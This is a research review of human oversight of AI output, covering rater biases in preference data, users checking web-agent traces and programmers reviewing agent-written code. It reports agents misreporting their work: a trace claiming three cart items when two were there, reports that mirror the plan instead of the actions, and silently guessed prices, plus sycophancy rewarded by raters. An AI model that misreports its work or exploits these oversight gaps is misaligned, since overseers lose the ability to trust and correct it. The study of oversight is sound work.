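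De Langis and colleagues take the link between re-reading and agreement as a sign that deliberate review goes with better ratings. PreferRead has no answer key, so it can show only that raters who re-read agreed more. The difficulty of the pair could explain much of the rest, since two answers of similar quality would make people both hesitate and disagree. Word coverage had no clear link with agreement (0.58 among raters who agreed, 0.57 among those who did not), and the researchers conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if all three skip a last paragraph that contains an error.

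### Skipped endings in longer answers

The blurred page makes reading harder, so people may give up sooner than usual. It also keeps them from glancing ahead to a heading or a conclusion. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, seven people complained that the mouse tracking slowed their reading, while eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate. Psychologists have found that mouse tracking picks up reading effects about as well as eye tracking does, but they had mostly tested it on one or two sentences. Raters may therefore skip more or less on the blurred page than they normally would.

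Answers have also become much longer. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed votes from Arena, a public website where people ask two unnamed models a question and pick the better answer. In votes from 2024 and 2025, answers averaged 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, and a tenth were longer than about 1,700 tokens.

PreferRead's implications for long answers depend on why people stop reading. They would miss about 120 words of a 600-word answer if they skip the last fifth of whatever they read, but most of it if they lose patience after about 110 words. PreferRead cannot show which is true, and long answers often have headings and closing summaries that let readers jump to the end. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website similar to Arena, notes earlier evidence that the opening of an answer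 disproportionately influences the verdict. It also warns that some users may not read both answers carefully.

If raters don't read the ends of answers, training won't penalize the model for mistakes or missing caveats there. Researchers could test whether raters read endings by placing the same error in the first paragraph for some raters and in the last for others, then comparing how often each group rejects the answer. As a possible remedy, De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of each answer.

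### Eye movements during rating

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker instead of a blurred page to record 24 people reading two answers to a prompt on separate screens. The participants, who all had at least a master's degree, rated each answer and then picked the better one. The answers averaged only 58 words. The researchers call them LLM-generated but describe their source, OpenAssistant Conversations, as a human-generated dataset.

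The participants' eyes skipped about half of the words. PreferRead's average coverage of 55 per cent for answers looks less alarming given that ordinary reading leaves similar gaps. The gaps near the ends of answers are more worrying, because the short and predictable words that readers usually skip should be spread throughout the text.

People paid slightly more attention per word to rejected answers than to preferred ones, with longer total reading times and more fixations. The effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation. The "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, so the result shows how people read answers that others had ranked lower. Such answers may be harder to follow. They were also shorter, and people may read short texts more closely.

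### Confident answers

Gaze data show where raters looked but not which features influenced their choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested one such feature, a confident tone. They first had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts for overall quality and another group mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

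The researchers next used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though that alone doesn't show which caused which.

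The researchers used their own judgement as the standard, which they admit was not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. Still, deliberately changing the tone gives stronger evidence than a correlation in existing ratings. Hosking and colleagues also included answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affects everything else a rater is asked to judge.

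### Length, formatting and citations

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, but a longer answer may also be a better one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to separate length from quality with practising lawyers. They had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document in a pair was almost always longer. The model then rewrote the weaker document in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and twelve lawyers who had already judged those pairs judged them again. The share of pairs in which they preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

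The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance. The calculation assumes that rewriting changed nothing else that affected their choices, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

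The timings suggest that the lawyers did not read everything. In the main experiment, the median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the two documents differed in length by a median of about 600 words. Most people would need more than 1.9 minutes to read the extra words alone. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in pairs, so some of the text was already familiar, but they still had little time to read closely.

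Other studies found weaker effects of length. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. They added differences in length to the Bradley–Terry model and estimated a coefficient of 0.334, which means that one extra unit of length on their normalised scale raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50 to about 58 per cent. For simple factual questions, the figure was about 54 per cent. *SciArena* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.141 for questions about scientific literature, which also gives about 54 per cent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a modest length bias and concludes that length alone cannot separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

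*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 rated pairs. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, keeping the rest as similar as they could. On average, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with these features (−0.12), while a reward model's choices correlated positively (+0.36). Reward models strongly favoured lists and disagreed with the human majority about them only about 15 per cent of the time, so people do seem to have liked the lists.

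This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from the lawyers. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened short answers with redundant phrases, which a reader can easily spot. Extra pages in a legal memo may contain something useful, and a reader needs time to check whether they do.

Citations can also sway raters who never open the sources. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the cited pages in about 800 conversations supported the answers' claims. Users appeared to favor supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, with coefficients for user preference of 0.285 and 0.273. The analysis is correlational, so answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

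Raters seem more discerning on scientific questions. *SciArena* reports a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that people prefer fewer but more varied citations, and penalise answers whose in-text citations do not match the reference list. Part of the difference may be that raters can see a mismatch with the reference list on the page, but have to follow a link to learn that a real source is irrelevant.

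Fradkin and colleagues estimate that Arena users still valued accuracy more than any other feature, although style also mattered and people differed widely in how much weight they gave to each. However, a language model scored the answers for accuracy, so an error that both the model and the voters missed would not be counted.

### Flattery

A rater may be right to prefer an answer that agrees with the user, because the user may have said something true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and whether the answer endorsed it. They first checked that the model matched human verdicts about 92 per cent of the time.

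Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap between the two shares of pairs was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data from which PreferRead draws its pairs, 8.6 in Arena votes, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In most cases the preference was clearest where agreement was appropriate. In the Anthropic data, for instance, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

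Arena votes were a troubling exception, with a gap of 23.4 points in favour of agreeable answers on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena users judge answers to their own questions, so some are being told that they are right about their own lives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people choose differently in that role than when asked to rate answers with values in mind. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role.

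### Why raters disagree

Raters might disagree because some pairs have no clear winner, because people want different things, or because of how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset in two formats. In one, students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other, they saw both answers and picked one or neither. Two students judged each pair, and each student judged the same material in both formats.

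Raters agreed with each other about as much when comparing answers as when scoring them, which is evidence against the common belief that comparisons give more reliable data. But only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends more on the format and the raters. However, each item had only two raters, so some items would move in or out of the disputed group by chance alone.

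The students were hardly more consistent with themselves than with each other. The preference implied by a student's separate scores for two answers matched that student's direct choice 60 per cent of the time, while direct choices by two different students matched 59 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches between a student's scores and direct choices involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Reversals were much rarer, at about 12 per cent.

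Inconsistent raters can change the final result. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* excluded the most inconsistent raters of harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and then explained each choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. The raters failed to report the swap 91 per cent of the time. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

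This supports Nisbett and Wilson's warning about explanations people give after the fact. It is weaker evidence for Wu's interpretation that the choices themselves are unstable, because participants could no longer see the two answers side by side and about 40 per cent of them showed some awareness of the swaps. Some may have noticed a swap but assumed the website had made a mistake. A more direct test would give the same raters the same pairs in the same format a week later and count how often they choose differently.

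## Users checking a web agent's finished work

A web agent is an AI program that operates a browser for its user. When it finishes a job, the user usually gets an answer and a record of how the agent reached it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use such records to check the answer. Each study had twelve participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that can browse websites, run code and handle files. Some of the researchers had helped build it.

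### What an agent trace shows

Magentic-UI's agent trace begins with the task and a plan. Under each step, the user sees a line of text for every action, such as a search or a click, and a short summary once the step is complete. The software saves screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The trace ends with a summary and the answer. While the agent is working, the user can watch the browser live, take over the mouse or change the plan.

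In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web-agent traces step by step. The traces averaged about twelve steps, of which only about three contained anything a reviewer would need to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The screenshots record what was in the browser, but the agent writes the plan, explanations and summaries, and these can be wrong. One participant had the agent add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the trace, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

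Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions in thousands of programming sessions. On average, a report mentioned only about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report contained about four claims. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. These findings may not apply to web agents, but they give reviewers a reason not to treat a report that matches the plan as proof that the agent followed it.

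### The aquarium passes

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and thought aloud. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online cart and to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe website. They also asked it how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times a year.

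The answer is a short sum:

saving = 4 × (2a + c₅ + c₂) − m

Here a is the adult day price, c₅ and c₂ are the prices for the two children, and m is the cost of the annual passes. Twelve attempts produced an answer, and ten were wrong. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. With four visits, a guess that is $5 too high overstates the saving by $20. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer.

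The sum also depends on choices that the question doesn't specify. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest price or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The researchers accepted such default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so they could have counted more errors under a stricter standard.

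When a web agent guesses a price, the total looks as complete as one based on a real price. Silent defects in code are similarly hard for programmers to spot. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that programmers found these defects more often just after a visible failure.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about what appear to be the same sessions. One participant went through the code and all the screenshots, while another only glanced at results as they appeared. Four looked further only if something in the output seemed wrong. One realised that the agent was not taking the aquarium's prices from the official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it". An eye tracker might have shown that this person looked at the right cue, but we know only from the think-aloud comment that they understood it and decided not to act.

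Supervising the agent as it works may not solve this. In a study of 48 people, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*) tested four ways of overseeing an agent. The agent took fewer problematic actions when oversight centred on the plan, but people's success at intervening once they could see a problem did not improve as much.

### Flowchart, citation and specification

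The trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays and tested them in a second study. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first. Each participant imagined returning to nine finished tasks, three with each display, and thought aloud while deciding whether each answer was correct. They could also say they did not have enough information to tell.

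The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots. The specification display lists the requirements for a correct answer rather than the order of events, with a tick beside each requirement the agent has met. It then lists the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes does not want to bring guests. The full trace was available with all three displays.

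| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Reviewers did best with the specification display, but each display had its own tasks, so the two wrong answers shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. The scoring also differed between displays. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply to both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. The sample was also small. Even if all the judgements were independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the flowchart and the specification would run from −2 to 54 percentage points.

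People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification than with the other displays. They consulted the full trace eight times with the specification, four with the flowchart and two with the citations. Several complained that the list of requirements was hard to connect to what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this difficulty may have been useful because it made people think harder.

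### Why people accepted wrong answers

Six of the twelve participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical". Four mentioned the presence of evidence, including one who said the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

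The recognition-primed decision model would predict this, since a sensible search on a sensible website looks like typical good work. But an agent can search sensibly and still misread a price. A reasonable process is good evidence only if it is much less common among wrong answers than among right ones:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(reasonable | right) / P(reasonable | wrong)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process would then raise the chance that an answer is right only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

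Looking at the agent's process helped some people. One participant rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the people recommending them had children. Reviewers can use an outline of the process to spot a missing step, but it is much less useful for spotting a step that the agent carried out badly.

The reasons people gave are open to Nisbett and Wilson's objection, because participants wrote them after reaching a verdict, in reply to "Why or why not?" The low catch rate with the flowchart, which emphasizes process most, is consistent with those reasons, but it comes from the comparison with unmatched tasks. *Waypoint* (2026) offers some outside support by citing earlier research in which plausible plans led people to trust agents too much. A direct test would show people the same wrong answers with and without the agent's process and compare how often they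 accept them.

### The specification display against the full trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was uncertain, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

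Twelve new participants each checked eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. In one wrong answer, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the correct figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. They judged each answer right or wrong and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

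Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD × (1 − 3 / (4·df − 1))

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages. The last term corrects for small samples, in which the uncorrected figure tends to be too large. For two separate groups of scores, df is the total number of scores minus two. For example, the confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer averaged 4.82 with the new display and 3.64 with the ordinary trace, and the pooled standard deviation was 1.34. The difference of 1.18 points is therefore 0.88 standard deviations. There were 11 such judgements with each display, so df is 20, the correction is 0.96 and g is 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

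| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
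| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they did not catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

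A more troubling result is that people using the new display were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) as in the right ones (4.71). With the ordinary trace, people were much surer of the answers they accepted when those answers were right (5.05) than when they were wrong (3.64), and a manager could have used that difference to choose which approvals to double-check.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed, since some marked requirements the agent had not met. Participants also tended to check the parts of a task that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, that would mean confirming the multiplication but overlooking the guessed price.

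Zhang, Hwang and Nam found a similar pattern with a different display, which reopens the web pages an agent relied on and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any they thought were wrong. Those who ended with a correct answer took 130 seconds on average with the display and 168 without it. People corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with the display and 17 of 28 without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. Average confidence was higher with the display, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. That average covers all the answers, so it does not show how confident people were when they missed an error.

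### What twelve people can show

A study of twelve people is good at revealing that a problem exists but much worse at measuring the size of an effect. If one user in five would accept an answer because the process looked reasonable, there is a 93 per cent chance that a group of twelve would include at least one such user (1 − 0.8¹²). The interval for accuracy in the third study runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the new display could still improve or reduce accuracy. If the true effect were 0.18, researchers would need roughly 240 people, each using both displays, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

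The interval for time saved when catching errors includes zero. The interval for the difference in people's confidence when they missed errors barely excludes zero, but the calculation treats the 22 judgements as if each came from a different person, when some participants contributed several. The comparison also covers only missed errors, and people may have missed different errors with each display. The confidence result is more credible because Zhang, Hwang and Nam also found a rise in confidence, and because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were reporting a flaw in their own design.

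Participants also knew they were looking for errors, and many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but that could make users more complacent.

### When the standard of correctness shifts

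Researchers can count errors only if they know what the user wanted, which often changed in the first study. Five participants added items they wanted after seeing the options, and three asked for the results in a different format. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

The error rate in the recipe task depends heavily on which answers count as correct. Of ten completed attempts, one gave the expected answer, five were wrong, and the researchers classed the other four as acceptable. In three of these four, the agent had reached a reasonable list by a route the researchers had not anticipated. In the fourth, the participant had noticed an error and did not mind it. The error rate is 50 per cent by the researchers' standard and 90 per cent if only the expected answer counts.

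*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported the same thing among nine experienced developers grading a language model's outputs, and called it criteria drift. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to see some outputs to work those criteria out. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of mistake, and others relaxed one. Two developers had required every name in a list to be a proper noun, but decided after seeing more lists that it was enough for most of the names to be. *AcCoRD* (2026) likewise notes that users may discover some of their preferences only by working with an agent.

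Researchers' standards can shift as well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues planned to score every verdict in the second study as right or wrong. While the study was running, they realised that "insufficient information" was a fair answer to several of the tasks, and they decided which tasks those were before analysing the results.

A fixed answer key can contain assumptions that a user does not share. The researchers noticed that where several answers were reasonable, the key tended to give the one that took the least work to reach. The agent did much the same. It treated the family as Washington residents for the children's museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but not for the aquarium, where claiming residency means ticking a box. Three participants in the third study disagreed with assumptions like these and would have changed them. If one of them rejects an answer that the key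 marks as right, the score goes down even though the answer was wrong for that person.

Agents also perform worse when users change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks either in a single message or through a simulated conversation in which the user revised and withdrew requests. The models fully solved 58 to 64 per cent of the tasks when given a single message, but only 18 to 26 per cent after the conversations with the most changes. In a separate test, conversations of the same length without revisions reduced performance only slightly. A user who has changed a request therefore has to check whether the result still includes anything from the old one.

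Researchers could separate missed errors from changed standards by asking users to list what would count as a correct answer before and after they see the agent's work. If a user approves an answer that fails both lists, they have missed an error. If it fails only the first, they may have changed their mind. But the first list will always have gaps because, as one developer in the 2024 study put it, "it's hard to know until you see it".

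## Programmers reviewing code written by agents

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a shared program and decides whether to accept it. Code reviewers have an advantage over people who check a web agent's shopping, because they can run the code and see what it does. Automatic tests compare the program's results with the correct ones, but they miss silent defects, which occur in cases that no one thought to include.

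Wurzel Gonçalves (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched and interviewed ten experienced reviewers as they worked through 25 reviews from their own queues. They typically built up the context of a change first, then read the code, tested it and handled the discussion around it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar sequence and fits it to the recognition-primed decision model. When an agent writes the code, the person who asked for the change is often the first to review it. That person knows what the change is for but may never have seen the code.

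### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing twelve regular AI users about times when they had accepted an AI's work without much checking. Most said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the AI had been right so far. Some did this knowingly, while others realised only later, including one who found that an article cited by an AI did not exist. People could also stay busy without judging anything. One described long exchanges with an agent made up of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

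The researchers followed up with an experiment to catch lapses that people had never noticed. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed, in an order that varied between participants.

Participants had to get the code through a set of automatic checks before submitting it. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had done.

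The billing task shows what a successful check required. The function had to work out what each member of a fitness business owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's version treated a refund as a cancellation and ignored it:

correct total = approved charges − refunds
agent's total = approved charges

If a member has paid $40 and received a $15 refund, the total should be $25, but the agent's code gives $40. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error. A sensible test with a cancelled charge would also miss it, because the agent handled cancellations correctly. A test with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would expose it, because the code would give $40 instead of zero. The reviewer then has to notice that $40 is wrong, correct the code and run it again.

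### Where the checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects through these stages.

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delivers a silent defect | 71 | |
| Reviewer makes some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Reviewer checks a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 62% |
| The check produces evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% |
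| Reviewer recognises the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Reviewer resolves it | 26 | 87% |

Reviewers resolved two more defects outside this sequence, at least one by reading the code directly, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent. By far the largest drop is between making a check and making a relevant one. In 23 attempts, reviewers made a generic check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. Together with the six attempts in which reviewers relied on the required checks alone, these account for 29 of the 43 misses.

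The other 14 misses came later in the review. Five reviewers tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, five had the evidence but did not understand what it meant, and four recognised the problem but failed to fix it. A tool that only told people to test more would have done little to help any of these groups.

In interviews afterwards, one participant said of the test cases and the required checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another had asked the agent to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs where programs often fail, which left the agent to decide what those were. A more successful reviewer noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, so they tested this themselves and found the error.

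The stages are somewhat less certain than the table suggests. Two people classified a sample of the messages and test runs and agreed on 75 per cent of them (a kappa of 0.63). Silent reading leaves little trace in a log, so some reviewers whose checks looked generic may have thought hard about the right risk and still missed the error.

The overall rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of twelve people caught the billing error, but only one of twelve caught a fault in a timetable program that was supposed to merge overlapping classes. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the program also merged classes that ran back to back.

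### Confidence, time and practice

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had dealt with the defect and 4.12 when they had not, and in the second round it was 4.22 and 3.94.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for defects they missed. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they caught. But people who usually gave high ratings did not check more than people who usually gave low ones, so a manager would need to know each reviewer's usual rating to interpret a new one. People also gave these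 ratings at the end of a task, and finding a defect may make someone feel thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must come from the time spent repairing the defects they found. Spending longer also didn't guarantee a correct result, since participants spent about six minutes on the billing task, which most of them got right, and almost nine on the timetable task, which nearly all of them got wrong.

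Programming skill seemed to help participants resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Reviewers resolved 18 of 35 defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make an extra check, and over 90 per cent did so in each round. The clearest change was in how often people recognised a defect after producing evidence that revealed it, which rose from 11 of 15 people in the first round to 19 of 20 in the second.

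This could mean that feedback teaches people to check better. But every participant received the feedback, so there is no comparison group, and they also had more practice by then. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". A programmer at work rarely gets such a clear hint that the next piece of code may be wrong.

### Gaze, heart rate and the memory of a failure

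Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear smart glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing. They hoped these signals might show when someone had stopped paying proper attention. Participants made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they caught the defect than on tasks where they missed it (147 against 167), but the pattern reversed among the sixteen people who had one success and one miss. The overall difference therefore seems to come more from differences between the people than from how they were reviewing.

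Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from misses either, but keyboard logs did better. People spent 62 per cent of their time not typing when working on defects they resolved, compared with 43 per cent on defects they missed. This fits the idea that they stopped to read and think more on the defects they resolved.

Several interviewees had said that an obvious mistake prompted them to check properly, and the experiment found some evidence that this effect may be brief. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced one correct piece of work in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled the rate. Overall, people caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent). The researchers call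 the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive, which seems right.

### Reviewing a statement of what the code should do

Some researchers propose that people review a short statement of what a program must do and let the computer check the program against it. Such a statement can be an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

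Researchers gave 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, short functions paired with assertions that older language models had written. Participants assumed each function was correct and judged whether the assertion described it properly. One function took two lists and returned the items they shared, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats. If both lists contained the number 1 and the first contained it twice, the function would correctly return it once, but the assertion would raise an error. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw this assertion noticed it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one approved it.

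Across all the functions, programmers recognised 73.9 per cent of correct assertions and 49.0 per cent of incorrect ones. A general leaning towards approval explains part of this gap. The programmers accepted 51.0 per cent of the incorrect assertions, so they approved about 62.5 per cent of assertions overall. Someone who approved that share at random would be right about 62.5 per cent of the correct assertions and 37.5 per cent of the incorrect ones. The programmers did only about 11.5 percentage points better on each kind.

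Programmers did not always lean this way. On a function about brackets, 82 per cent spotted the incorrect assertion and only 18 per cent accepted the correct one. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, much as it was with the silent defects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

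Kaufman and Murali added plain-English comments to some assertions. Even accurate comments did not make people's judgements significantly better than having no comment. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and they made people more confident than having no comment (4.25 against 3.99). A partial explanation may be easy to follow because it leaves out the difficult part.

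To find out why people missed errors, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Participants compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, followed the logic, tried examples that should pass, looked for examples that should fail, or relied on intuition. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the mistakes, because people may rely on it more when an assertion is difficult.

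The programmers mostly looked for a failing example after they had begun to suspect a problem. They used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed an impression they already had. This habit fits the recognition-primed decision model, but it is a poor way to find silent defects.

The functions were short and the models were old, so the rates may differ for current work. The researchers expect longer programs to make the task harder. Newer models may also make fewer of the mistakes that a careful comparison would expose, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes could be difficult to catch.

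### How developers oversee agents at work

People at work can change how they divide a job, set limits in advance or ask a colleague. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, most of them daily. Thirteen had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers found that the developers did much of their oversight before the agent had written any code.

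Developers began by setting limits, which the researchers call *a priori control*. Some wrote standing instructions or listed files that the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control, partly because they did not know how the agent worked or because another team had set it up.

In *co-planning*, developers then worked out with the agent how to do the task. They revised the agent's plan, broke the job into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. It was hard to know how much to spell out. An experienced programmer assumes requirements such as security without being told, but an agent may ignore them unless the prompt mentions them. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone for long, because it would make an important technical decision and then a different one hours later.

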